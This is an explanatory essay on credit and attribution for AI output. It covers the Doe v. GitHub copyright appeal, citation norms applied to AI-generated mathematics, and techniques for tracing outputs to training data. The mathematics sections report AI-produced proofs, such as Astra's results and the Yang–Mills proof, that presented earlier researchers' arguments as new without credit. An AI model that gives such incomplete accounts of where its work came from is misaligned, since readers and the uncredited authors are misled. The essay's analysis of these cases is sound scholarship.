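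The court redacted most of the code, so outsiders cannot judge how original it was. The defendants also objected that no ordinary user would enter such prompts, since a person who has the start of a file usually has the rest. That is a reasonable objection to using these tests to measure how often Copilot copies. The judge held that it did not matter for standing, which requires that a plaintiff has suffered or risks a real injury, and allowed the three programmers to seek damages.

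Judge Tigar now also agreed with the defendants that section 1202(b) applies only when someone removes copyright management information from an identical copy. The programmers' own complaint alleged that Copilot's output was often verbatim but "even more often" a modification. The judge described the examples as variations or functional equivalents and did not separately discuss Doe 5's test, which allegedly produced verbatim output.

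The programmers added new evidence in a second amended complaint. Copilot now had an optional filter that checked its suggestions against public code, which they took as an admission that it produced copies. They also cited research by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showing that larger models memorise more. In June 2024 the Northern District of California dismissed the claim with prejudice. The judge noted that the same research had found that Copilot "rarely emits memorized code in benign situations". Because other district courts had rejected the identicality rule, he allowed an immediate appeal.

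Bloomberg Law's *Copyright Suit Over Github, AI Coding Tool Vexes Ninth Circuit* (2026) reported from the February hearing that the appeal judges had trouble deciding where to draw the line. They ruled for the defendants on 16 September. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, Judge Miller (2026) first held that the programmers had standing because they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk that Copilot would reproduce their code without credit. This part of the ruling helps other authors. In 2024 a New York judge had dismissed a similar suit by the news site Raw Story because the site had shown no concrete injury.

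The court rejected the programmers' main claim, the "output" theory, that Copilot removed their notices whenever it produced their code without those notices. Copilot generates code from patterns in its parameters rather than starting with a file and deleting its header, and in Miller's words this creates "new works that never contained that information". *Doe v. Github* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported the defendants, quotes a later passage of the opinion that requires plaintiffs to allege facts showing that someone removed or altered the CMI. The absence of CMI from a similar or derivative work is not enough, though CCIA acknowledges that similarity can still be circumstantial evidence of removal.

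By this reasoning, even a perfect copy of the date function might not violate section 1202 if the model generated it from its parameters. The result could differ if the assistant had fetched the file and displayed the function without its notice, because it would then have removed the notice from an existing copy.

The programmers also claimed, under an "input" theory, that the defendants made identical copies of their code and stripped the notices before training. The panel refused to consider this theory because, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*, the programmers had not given the court enough notice that they wanted to pursue it. The Ninth Circuit has therefore not decided whether a developer may remove notices while preparing training data.

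Two contract claims survive, one against all the defendants for breaching the open-source licences and one against GitHub for selling licensed code. The district court had put both on hold during the appeal. The claims may bring in little money, because the programmers gave the code away and Judge Tigar has ruled out both punitive damages and a share of the defendants' profits. An order to supply the missing notices could be worth more to the programmers.

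News coverage does not mention a petition for rehearing, which is normally due within 14 days. The programmers have until 15 December 2026 to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case, though an extension or a timely rehearing petition would make the deadline later.

### Exact copies, near-copies and new works

The programmers' best argument against the identicality rule was that anyone could evade it. Their *Appellants' Opening Brief* gives the example of a publisher who strips George Orwell's name from *1984* and ends the opening sentence with an exclamation mark. The publisher would escape liability because the two texts would no longer be identical. The programmers also pointed out that nearby provisions refer to an "identical copy" or "exact copies", while section 1202 mentions only "copies", so Congress evidently knew how to require an exact match.

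The *Doe 1 v. Github* page on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a site that tracks AI litigation, lists a brief supporting the programmers from the Authors Guild and several publishers' associations. Publishers have an interest in the question because a chatbot can easily change a few words of a news article, so a rule limited to exact copies would give them little protection.

EFF and Public Knowledge worried about people who quote or adapt works lawfully. A reviewer who quotes a page of a novel normally leaves out the copyright notice, and a search engine shows thumbnails of photographs without their captions. Courts have approved such thumbnails as fair use, along with a Green Day concert video that included altered street art and a school choir's arrangement of a pop song. The two groups argued that a looser rule would expose all these people to a second claim, with penalties high enough to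 make many of them settle.

They concede in their brief that most fair users would eventually win because of the statute's other limits, including the knowledge requirements. The disagreement is therefore largely about the cost of litigating until then, which is serious for a small website facing a minimum of $2,500 per violation but much less so for Microsoft.

The Ninth Circuit's focus on removal addresses both worries better than an identicality requirement does. The publisher in the Orwell example removed a name from an existing copy and would be liable despite the exclamation mark, while a reviewer who types out a paragraph removes nothing. But the test gives authors little protection when a model produces the near-copy. In *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, written for EFF, Mullin (2026) calls the ruling a win for "internet users and programmers", although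 the programmers who brought the case are unlikely to agree.

Six months before the ruling, Bersh proposed keeping the identicality requirement specifically for language models. She argues that section 1202 has become broader than copyright itself because claimants need not show that copyright protects the material, most courts recognise no fair use defence, and the damages can be disproportionate. She also thinks the knowledge requirements do little to limit it. Since training necessarily separates text from its notices, she fears that a literal reading would outlaw language models before any court had finished deciding whether training is fair use.

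Under her rule, a developer would be liable only when an output exactly matches training data, because in those cases the removal of copyright management information is clear and the developer could have avoided it. She compares this with section 1202's existing allowance for broadcasters when keeping that information would be technically infeasible or cause undue financial hardship.

The comparison with broadcasters supports some allowance for technical limits, but it does not explain why liability should require an exact match. According to the complaint, as quoted by the Northern District of California, Copilot's filter blocks a suggestion if it finds "a match, or a near match" in public code. If a developer can detect near-copies of 150 characters, technical difficulty is a poor reason to excuse all of them. Bersh's rule would still be stricter than the Ninth Circuit's in one respect,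 because it would make a developer liable for exact copies without separate proof that someone removed a notice.

### Removing notices before training

Claims that a developer removed credit or copyright notices are stronger when they concern training data, because a developer who prepares a dataset handles existing copies. Software that extracts the main text of a web page often discards the author's name and the copyright line along with menus and advertisements. In *The Intercept Media v. OpenAI*, a New York judge let a removal claim proceed in February 2025, after the news site alleged that OpenAI had used such software on its articles. Sookman reports that Judge Stein's December 2025 ruling also allows claims of intentional removal to survive a motion to dismiss.

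After surviving a motion to dismiss, plaintiffs must still show why the developer removed the copyright notices. Developers have an innocent explanation, which is that repeated boilerplate makes poor training text. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a case about books used to train Meta's Llama models, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta stripped the notices so that Llama would not repeat them and reveal what it was trained on. Judge Chhabria initially found that inference reasonable enough for the claim to continue.

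The judge rejected the section 1202 claim in June 2025 after finding, on the evidence before him, that Meta's training was fair use. EFF and Public Knowledge quote him as saying that Congress would not have excused fair users from infringement "only to open them back up to DMCA liability". His reasoning is sensible because section 1202 requires a link to some infringement, but it isn't settled law. Bersh cites a 2015 New Jersey ruling, *Murphy v. Millennium Radio*, which held that a fair use finding does not rule out liability, because a defendant could still have meant to help someone else infringe.

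Music publishers are pursuing a related claim against Anthropic over song lyrics, alleging that the company removed copyright management information (CMI) by design. In March 2025 Judge Lee observed that, on the publishers' own account, Claude sometimes credits the lyrics it produces, which arguably undermines the theory. Bersh disagrees, arguing that training breaks up the notices with everything else and that the model later reassembles only some of them. That is a fair answer to the judge's point. She also argues that even a correct credit amounts to removal, since the user cannot know it is correct without finding the original. This goes too far, because a songwriter's name gives the user something to search for.

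Anthropic cited *Doe v. GitHub* to Judge Lee the day after the Ninth Circuit decided it, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026). The court scheduled a hearing for 21 October. The ruling should help Anthropic against any claim based only on lyrics that appear without credit. It helps less if the publishers can prove that Anthropic deleted names from copies of the lyrics before training.

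Individual artists have also struggled to prove this. Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now* reports that a California judge dismissed a Los Angeles artist's claim that Meta removed CMI from art it used for training, but allowed the artist to amend it. Such an artist knows what the published file contained but usually cannot see what the developer did to its copy.

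## What academic citation norms ask of AI-generated work

Copyright law and licences don't require credit for most borrowed ideas. Universities and journals still require a scholar who publishes a chatbot's account of a historian's argument about lighthouses to cite the historian's book.

### What the duty covers

US federal rules for government-funded research define plagiarism as taking another person's "ideas, processes, results, or words" without appropriate credit. A chemist who borrows the design of a colleague's experiment must therefore cite that colleague, even if every sentence of the new paper is original.

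Researchers also credit priority, meaning who made a discovery first. A mathematician who proves a theorem and then learns that someone published it ten years earlier must cite the earlier paper, despite having copied nothing. Copyright has no such rule, so two people who independently write the same thing can each own their version.

The duty to credit sources also outlasts copyright. Copyright in Emmy Noether's papers ended in the EU in 2005, but a physicist who presented her theorem about symmetries and conservation laws as a new discovery would still be plagiarising. Physicists can use the theorem without a reference because it is common knowledge in their field, though a paper for another field may need one.

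The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, a June 2026 statement endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, includes among the field's values that specific authors take both credit for their results and responsibility for their correctness.

Journals enforce the duty by correcting or retracting papers, and universities by disciplining or dismissing staff. Much of the remaining pressure comes from reputation, since researchers depend on their colleagues for jobs and grants. But these sanctions work best on people who need a journal or a university. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog. No journal editor had a chance to hold one back over a missing citation, and the federal rules don't apply to research that a company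 pays for itself, so only reputation is left to enforce the duty.

### Rules on authorship, disclosure and references

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals on misconduct, decided in 2023 that an AI system cannot be an author. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is because nobody can hold the system accountable for its errors. COPE makes the human authors responsible for the whole paper, including anything a tool produced.

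The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, also rules out AI authors. It asks authors to disclose AI use both at submission and in the paper itself. They must be able to state that the paper, including any AI-generated passages, contains no plagiarism, and they must give full references for quoted material. The committee does not accept AI-generated material as a primary source.

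Springer Nature asks authors to describe AI use in the methods section but exempts copy-editing. ICLR, a large machine learning conference, required authors at its 2026 meeting to disclose their use of language models and held them responsible for false statements a model wrote. It warned that it could reject offending papers without review.

In *On AI Disclosures*, the computer scientist Kretschmer (2026) argues that journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences should require detailed disclosures of AI use. The essay opens with its own disclosure, which names the model and lists its tasks: finding examples and legal precedents, recalling half-remembered words and helping with the bibliography. Kretschmer wrote all the text. A disclosure like this is far more useful than a bare statement that the author used AI, because readers can see which parts to check.

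Few authors disclose that they used AI. Castellacci and colleagues cite research finding that only 1.5 percent of medical manuscripts mentioned using a language model, and that readers rated work 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale when they knew AI had helped. Disclosure therefore puts honest authors at a disadvantage while benefiting everyone else, so Castellacci and colleagues doubt that voluntary rules can work. They want disclosure to be mandatory, with more detail required where mistakes would be harder to notice and do more damage.

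Klowden and Tao (2026) observe in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* that many academics regard undisclosed AI writing as comparable to plagiarism, and that this stigma has led some users to hide it more carefully.

### Why citing the model is not enough

Lemley and Ouellette object that disclosing a chatbot's help still leaves the historian uncredited. Klowden, who studies art, and Tao, a mathematician, ask whether ordinary citation can credit hundreds or thousands of hidden contributors, or whether citing the AI model is adequate. They leave the question open, but citing the model alone is not enough. A reference to a chatbot gives readers only a product name, so they cannot examine the historian's evidence, and the chatbot may give a different answer next month.

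Naming the model is still right, because other researchers need to know which instrument produced a result and what faults it has. Biologists name their microscopes for the same reason. But naming the model doesn't replace citing the source of an idea, just as naming a microscope doesn't replace citing the biologist who first described the cell.

If a user cannot find the source of an AI system's claim, the honest options are to establish the claim independently, to say that the system suggested it and that they could not find a source, or to leave it out.

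### Borrowed ideas and invented references

Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi tested how often AI-generated research borrows ideas without credit in *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025). They asked 13 experts to search for existing work that resembled 50 AI-written research proposals, whereas earlier studies had asked experts to rate how novel such proposals seemed. The experts judged that 12 of the 50 (24 percent) either paraphrased an existing method step by step or borrowed significantly from earlier work. Researchers who wrote the earlier papers then checked these matches. None of the sources received credit, and automated plagiarism detectors were inadequate at catching the borrowing.

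Experts told to look for copying may see too much of it, which is why the check by the original authors matters. With only 50 documents, the true rate for these systems could plausibly be anywhere from about 14 to 37 percent, and the models are now old. The study's more lasting lesson is that a reviewer who only asks whether an idea feels new will miss borrowing from a paper the reviewer has not read.

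Much stronger models have had the same problem. In August 2026 mathematicians objected to ten results from OpenAI's Astra, a model then in development, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. One result improved the best estimate of how tightly balls can fit together in spaces of a thousand or more dimensions. The proof depended on an argument from a 2016 paper by Stephen Miller and a collaborator but presented it as new.

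Another of the ten settled a long-standing question in group theory, the mathematics of symmetry. Its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. OpenAI had announced that the ten problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade", but later corrected that wording. The company also promised small updates to the paper and told Scientific American that it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians.

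An invented reference is a different fault, because it credits a publication that does not exist. Castellacci and colleagues report an audit, announced by Columbia University's nursing school, of 2.5 million papers in the medical index PubMed. It found one fabricated reference per 277 papers in the first weeks of 2026, compared with one per 2,828 in 2023. Most papers still contain none, but the rate rose about tenfold. The timing suggests that AI is the cause, though the rates alone don't establish how each reference got into a paper.

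Fabricated references are fairly easy to catch because a publisher can look up every entry before printing a paper. That check would not have caught the missing reference to Miller's work, because it only confirms that the listed works exist. Catching an omission takes a reader who knows the field or a thorough search for the idea itself.

### When a model finds a known result again

If Miller's 2016 paper was in Astra's training data, the model might have reproduced the paper's argument or worked it out from more general mathematics. Outsiders cannot tell which, and OpenAI may not be able to either.

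In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), the nine-member Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) asks AI companies to search the literature thoroughly for ideas related to each proof and to cite whoever introduced an idea first, even if the model found it independently. This is the ordinary priority rule, and it suits AI well because it can be applied without knowing how the model arrived at an idea.

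AGMAI, which includes Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten, formed after OpenAI approached some of its members about an advisory board. They set up an independent body instead, and they take no payment for the work. More than 600 people answered AGMAI's call for views, and a clear plurality supported the recommendations. Because the respondents were self-selected, this is weak evidence of what mathematicians in general think.

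Independent discovery reduces blame for a missing citation more than it reduces the duty to cite. A mathematician who never saw a paper has not plagiarised it, while one who read it years ago and forgot has at least been careless. A model trained on the paper is closer to the forgetful reader. Its developer has less excuse than that reader, because the developer can easily run a search and correct the text before publication.

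Miller went further, accusing OpenAI of disregarding earlier work "in a deliberate way" and saying that this pointed to research misconduct. The published facts show the missing credit much more clearly than they show intent. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a Cambridge mathematician who criticised the group theory announcement, thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute the ideas in the paper, but blamed the company's publicity. Under the US federal rules, plagiarism counts as misconduct only if someone commits it intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. A developer that skipped the search again after the August complaints would have trouble blaming missing credit on bad luck.

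AGMAI says companies should not leave the literature search to others, even if searching for hundreds of papers takes a lot of work. It accepts that current models may not attribute ideas as well as mathematicians do, and wants companies to fund experts to finish the job. OpenAI put the token cost of all ten Astra results at $2,000, so it should be able to afford a few more hours of model time.

### The missing credit in the Yang–Mills proof

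A proof can be correct and still fail to credit its sources, as happened with OpenAI's work on quantum Yang–Mills theory. The theory describes the carriers of the force that holds atomic nuclei together, and physicists had used it for decades without a proof that its four-dimensional version is mathematically well defined. In autumn 2026 OpenAI gave its AI-generated proof to a panel of five outside experts chaired by the physicist David Gross.

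OpenAI had written the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. The committee mainly had to establish whether the theorem in the code was the one OpenAI had announced. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, reported on 25 November that the original formal theorem was slightly too weak. They wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. They also found that the earlier work behind the construction was "not properly credited".

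Lean could not have caught the second problem, because it checks whether each step of a proof follows from the ones before it, not whether an idea was stolen. Nearly half of the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October came with Lean code, which can raise confidence in the theorems but does not check the reference lists.

The committee's statement does not identify the earlier authors, so readers cannot tell whether OpenAI left out a few background papers or the central idea of the construction. Naming the authors would have let readers judge, and it would have given those authors some of the credit straight away.

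The dispute also tested a new way of enforcing citation norms. The committee had held back OpenAI's material while it reviewed whether the proof was correct and the attribution fair, and some people objected to the delay. Douglas and colleagues replied that the faults they found justify a short, fixed hold, so that a proof appears together with an account of what it establishes. But they thought the physics community should decide on such a policy. Until it does, they will release material as it arrives. On 25 November they published everything they still had, marked as unassessed.

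A short delay before publication would help the people whose work is missing from the citations. Most coverage of a breakthrough appears in the first few days, and a citation added a month later will reach far fewer readers. But during the delay nobody else can check or build on the proof, including the earlier authors, who may be best able to recognize where it relies on their work.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

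The Yang–Mills committee had a proof to compare with earlier work. The dispute over the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, is harder because the ideas at issue were unpublished. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had proved that a smooth outside force can drive a fluid's speed to infinity in these equations. The result solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

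Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked privately on related equations for about a year. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026), they used several AI tools, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. They built on research by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez Zoroa into how an outside force can make fluid equations break down.

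The Pioneer gives these dates, some from Buckmaster and some from OpenAI:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Whose account |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge obtain key results on related equations | Buckmaster |
| 22 August | Lean verifies their first AI-generated proof | Buckmaster |
| 1 September | OpenAI starts work after rumours that someone has solved two Millennium problems | OpenAI |
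| 3 September | Buckmaster contacts an OpenAI mathematician, having heard that news of the pair's progress had reached the company | Buckmaster |
| 5 September | OpenAI's agents reach their result | OpenAI |
| 6 September | Buckmaster speaks with OpenAI researchers | OpenAI |

On the day of the announcement, Scientific American reported Buckmaster's allegation that OpenAI took on the problem after learning that the pair were using a specific method on a related one. Voss (2026), in *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof*, describes a further suspicion that the pair's work in Codex influenced the model's output. OpenAI denies both claims, and Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) that the company says it never saw the unpublished work and that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced its model.

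Under academic citation norms, the credit owed depends on which of these happened. If someone at OpenAI had heard about the method and passed it to the agents, the paper should acknowledge Buckmaster and Alpöge, because researchers credit ideas they learn in conversation as well as those they read. A rumour that somebody had solved the problem would create a weaker obligation, because it would suggest that the problem was worth an expensive attempt without revealing the method. If the ideas reached the model through prompts, OpenAI would owe credit and would also have to explain how a customer's private research got there.

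The dates do not settle whether OpenAI borrowed ideas. OpenAI started on 1 September, before Buckmaster made contact but more than a week after the first verified proof, so details could have spread informally by then. A similar method would not prove borrowing either, since both sides could have started from Córdoba and Martínez Zoroa's research. If OpenAI's proof uses Córdoba and Martínez Zoroa's approach, it should cite them, whatever the truth about Buckmaster's prompts.

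OpenAI holds most of the evidence that could decide the question. AGMAI recommends that companies publish the prompts behind each mathematical result and explain how they came to use AI on that problem. In this case, the prompts would show whether a person had pointed the agents towards the disputed method. They would not show what the model learned in training. To find that out, someone, preferably from outside the company, would have to inspect OpenAI's data records.

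The Next Web noted that when OpenAI described its unreleased proof to journalists, the two mathematicians had already published papers on related problems, with code that anyone could check. Those papers protect their priority for the related results, but not for Navier–Stokes itself.

Buckmaster also alleges that the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck twice suggested leaving Alpöge off a possible joint paper because Alpöge worked for Anthropic. Their accounts of these private conversations differ. If Buckmaster's account is accurate, the suggestion broke a basic norm, since authorship depends on what a person contributed, not on their employer.

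On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration warning that competition between AI companies could damage the field. Voss lists attribution among their concerns. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) identifies the practical question for working researchers as whether they can safely use an AI company's tools on unpublished discoveries. A company's denial offers little reassurance to researchers who cannot inspect its records. Until companies offer better evidence, cautious mathematicians have reason to avoid entering their best ideas into these tools or to publish early.

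### Hidden contributors and the limits of a literature search

Researchers have always built on earlier work without citing all of it, but Castellacci and colleagues argue that AI breaks the chain of attribution in a new way, because a model keeps no links to the documents it draws on. They call for citation standards designed for AI and for new categories of contribution, which would separate a researcher's original framing of a problem from work done by AI.

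Castellacci and colleagues' argument is partly economic. If originators receive credit less reliably, the reward for original work falls, and researchers may turn to recombining existing work. Frye's doubts about whether credit motivates scholars apply here too. Castellacci and colleagues also rely on a standard growth model rather than on evidence that researchers have changed course.

AGMAI's approach implies a simpler reply, that a good literature search is still enough. A reference list has never recorded everything that shaped its author. A mathematician learns from thousands of lectures, papers and conversations but cites only the works a particular argument needs. Someone can look for those works after the argument is finished, whether a person or a model produced it. Experts traced the group theory result to the papers from 2016 and 2019 within days of the announcement.

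The reply is less convincing when an idea has no clear first author. *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, by Yuen, discusses an OpenAI proof that starts where Yuen's 2016 paper stopped. That paper is easy to cite, but the proof goes beyond it with techniques that Yuen thinks are "probably known, in some collective fashion" to specialists in two other areas of mathematics. A human author would probably cite a textbook or call the techniques standard, and an AI-generated paper can do the same. Many of the people who contributed to the techniques would therefore go unnamed under the existing exemption for common knowledge, as they would have if a person had written the proof.

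In *The Leiden Declaration*, Bachman expects AI-generated proofs to multiply faster than human ones. Some dilution of human credit may therefore be unavoidable, and Bachman sees nothing in the declaration's recommendations that would prevent it. Each mathematician may well get a smaller share of the attention, but that does not excuse leaving out a specific paper that a proof depends on.

AI can also make literature searches less reliable. Tao helped organise an effort in which AI research tools searched for existing literature on a website's list of open mathematical problems, and contributors posted the findings on the site. Klowden and Tao recount that the tools then began to rely on those posts as authoritative, which interfered with later searches for papers that the first ones had missed. A note that a search found nothing should therefore give the date and method of the search, and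 anyone who repeats the search should keep the tool from reading the note.

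## What counts as the source of an AI output

Anyone who wants an AI system to name its sources has to decide what counts as a source. Wührl and colleagues treat resemblance to the output, influence on it, and any use in the system as separate criteria because they rely on different techniques and would credit different people. The 2023 paper *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* calls support for an output "corroborative attribution" and influence on it "contributive attribution".

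### Works that resemble the output

Similarity-based attribution names works that resemble or support an output, whether or not the model relied on them. The simplest version looks for identical wording. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that does this for OLMo, a family of language models whose training data the non-profit Allen Institute for AI publishes in full. The tool searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens (words or word fragments). Once the model has finished an answer, the tool takes five steps:

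1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the training data. A stretch has to consist of whole words and cannot run on into the next sentence.
2. It keeps the stretches that are long and use uncommon words, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. For each stretch it fetches up to ten documents that contain it, picking ten at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping stretches, and extracts that come from the same document.
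5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that rewards sharing distinctive words with the question and the answer.

The search is fast because the index sorts every position in the training data alphabetically by the text that starts there. Software can then look up a phrase in about 40 steps, much as a person finds a word in a dictionary. The search took 4.46 seconds for an average answer of 458 tokens, on one machine with 64 virtual processors and 40 terabytes of disk. One such machine is affordable for a research demonstration, but a service with millions of users would need many.

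A verbatim match is often a poor source. In 98 test conversations, a language model acting as judge rated 63.3 percent of the top-ranked documents and 55.1 percent of the top five as relevant, which only meant that they were on the right topic. When OLMo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, Liu and colleagues' matching tool linked the line "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of fan fiction, although most people know it from the first *Hobbit* film. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matches as causes of the output or as citations for it.

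Exact matching also fails when a model changes a few names. If the coding assistant had renamed the variables in the date function, each new name would have cut a long match into short ones that many files share. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, deal with this in two stages. A neural network first picks the 100 stored snippets most similar to the fragment. The software then compares their fingerprints with the fragment's. Fingerprints are short codes computed from overlapping runs of five characters, so one changed name changes only a few of them.

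They tested both approaches on fragments cut from 100,000 code snippets. The score is 100 if the right file always ranks first and 50 if it always ranks second. For fragments of 60 tokens, or about six lines, exact matching scored 44.3 and the two-stage method scored 89.6. These figures may come from different mixes of renamed and unchanged code, but most of the gap is probably real, because the two-stage method's average score across all fragment lengths fell only four points when renaming became six times as likely.

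The code fragments came from known files, but a real assistant may reorder steps or combine several functions. Gurioli and colleagues left such code out because it may generalise from many files, in which case no single file is the correct source.

Facts are harder to trace than code because a model can state them in entirely new words. In *DataDignity* (May 2026), Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier built a benchmark for tracing facts to their source texts. They had language models write 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles about people, places and events that do not exist, then trained nine open models further on the articles. Since the facts appear nowhere else, a model that answers a question about them correctly must have learned the answer from those articles. The collection also includes "anti-documents", which keep an article's topic and style but lack the facts needed to answer the questions,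 so a search method that only recognises topics will wrongly rank them highly.

The main measure is Recall@10, the percentage of answers for which a correct document appears among the first ten results. The table compares the best of eleven existing search methods with a scorer that the researchers trained on answers whose sources they knew, using anti-documents as examples of wrong matches:

| How the question was asked | Best existing method | Trained scorer |
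|---|---|---|
| Directly | 55.7 | 77.2 |
| With many words swapped for unrelated ones | 39.1 | 44.4 |
| Inside a role-play | 42.9 | 62.5 |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7 | 59.2 |
| Indirectly | 12.0 | 17.7 |
| Average | 37.3 | 52.2 |

The scorer is a clear improvement, performing best in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and question type. It still missed the source of nearly a quarter of answers to direct questions and more than four-fifths of answers to indirect ones. It searched only a few thousand articles and their variants, and a collection of billions would contain many more plausible wrong candidates. The scorer can also use the model's internal activity, which outsiders cannot see in a closed model. Li and colleagues describe their system as an aid for human auditors and say it should not assign legal or causal responsibility automatically.

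Pictures need a different basis for comparison. *Training Data Attribution for Image Generation using Ontology-Aligned Knowledge Graphs* (Aivalis, Klampanos and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to describe every image in a fixed vocabulary. For a dress, the description covers features such as its shape, material and pattern. Software then ranks the training images by how many features they share with the generated one. This doesn't require access to the image generator, and an artist can see why two pictures matched. But shared features such as "striped" and "cotton" are general ideas, which copyright doesn't protect.

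### Works that influenced the output

Influence-based attribution estimates which training works, if removed, would have changed the output. The direct test is to remove a work, retrain the model and compare the outputs. Testing each work in the OLMo data separately would take 3.2 billion training runs.

Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the standard formula, which in slightly simpler notation is:

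I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

- **z** is a passage in the training data, and **q** is the output to be explained.
- **L** is the loss, a number that is high when the model gives the actual text a low probability.
- **∇L** is the gradient, a list showing how much the loss would rise or fall if each of the model's parameters increased slightly.
- **H** is the Hessian, a table showing how the gradient of the average training loss changes as the parameters change. Its inverse, **H⁻¹**, converts the pull of one passage into a shift in the parameters.
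- **ᵀ** means that one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results.

Read from right to left, the formula measures how z affected the parameters, estimates what their values would have been without z, and calculates how that change would affect q. A positive score means that removing z would have made the output less likely.

For a model with one parameter and 1,000 training passages, where ∇L(z) is 3, H is 4 and ∇L(q) is 2, the score is 2 × 3 ÷ 4 = 1.5. Removing the passage would move the parameter by about 3 ÷ (4 × 1,000) = 0.00075 and raise the loss on the output by twice that, or 0.0015.

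Real models are far too large for this calculation. With a billion parameters, H would have a billion billion entries, so researchers approximate it. The crudest method ignores H and compares gradients. K-FAC, a more careful method, treats the model's layers separately and breaks each layer's part of H into smaller pieces. Both methods compute a gradient for every training passage they score, which requires the model's parameters and its training data.

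The formula also relies on assumptions that don't hold for language models. One is that training ran until no small change in the parameters could reduce the loss, but developers usually stop earlier. Two training runs on the same data can also give different influences, because training involves some randomness.

Even an exact calculation would give too little credit to sources that repeat the same fact. If fifty web pages state a fact, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, because the other forty-nine still contain it. Each page therefore gets a score near zero, even though the model learned the fact from them. As a result, an author whose work many others have repeated could receive less credit than one whom nobody read.

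Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, measured how repetition affects the practical methods. They trained a four-billion-parameter model on invented facts and varied the number of documents that stated each one. As the number rose from 1 to 50, the share of correct documents recovered by a method called TRAK fell from about 90 percent to below 10 percent. The share for EK-FAC, a refinement of K-FAC, fell from 70 to 45 percent. Adding irrelevant documents phrased like the questions reduced TRAK's score to almost zero.

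They traced much of the failure to the way the methods score a document. Usually only a few words state the fact, but the methods average over every word in the document. The standard loss makes this worse because its gradient shrinks in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct word. If the model has learned a fact so well that p is 0.99, the word that states it counts for only a hundredth of its full weight. Removing the 1 − p factor and scoring each document by its ten strongest words raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

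The correction also helped on an older benchmark of real facts. Yu and colleagues removed the top-ranked documents and retrained the model. Accuracy fell by 8 percent when they used TRAK's original ranking and by 40 percent when they used the corrected one. This is good evidence that the new scores find documents that affect the model's accuracy. But the main tests covered facts that the model learned in a short extra round of training, with answers one token long, so the gains may be smaller for a paragraph from a commercial chatbot.

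Sindlinger and colleagues trained each small model from scratch twice, once on all the data and once without the sentences that mention a given fact. They kept the facts that only the full model had learned, then checked whether influence functions could find the removed sentences. For facts, at most 35 percent of the ten highest-ranked sentences were the right ones in a collection of openly licensed text, and at most 26 percent in Wikipedia. The methods did better on some points of grammar, reaching 86 percent for one construction.

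The wrong answers were seldom random. For a fact such as Paris being the capital of France, 66 percent of the top sentences from the Wikipedia-trained model mentioned only one of the two places, and 19 percent mentioned both. Some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." A sentence about Paris may well have helped the model learn the fact, so not all of these results are errors. But they don't help a reader check the claim, and Sindlinger and colleagues warn that payments based on such scores could be unfair.

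Results at larger scale are mixed. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) applied its method to a model with eight billion parameters and found that plain BM25 search was still better at finding documents that state a fact. It also found that influential documents and documents stating the fact overlapped more as models improved, which is a reason to expect more useful results from newer models. *STRIDE* (2026) compared influence estimates with models retrained on 256 subsets of the data. It outperformed earlier methods, two of which had correlations of only about 0.07 to 0.15 with the retrained models (1 would be perfect agreement). Its largest model had 1.38 billion parameters, and some competing methods were too slow to finish at that size.

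Checking the estimates also takes a lot of computation. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) used about 5,700 hours of graphics-processor time to validate influence scores for grammar by retraining. Without such checks, a developer has only the estimates, and *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores only weakly matched what happened when researchers removed or reweighted the data. For now, influence scores can help researchers choose which data to examine, but they are too unreliable for deciding who gets credit for a particular answer.

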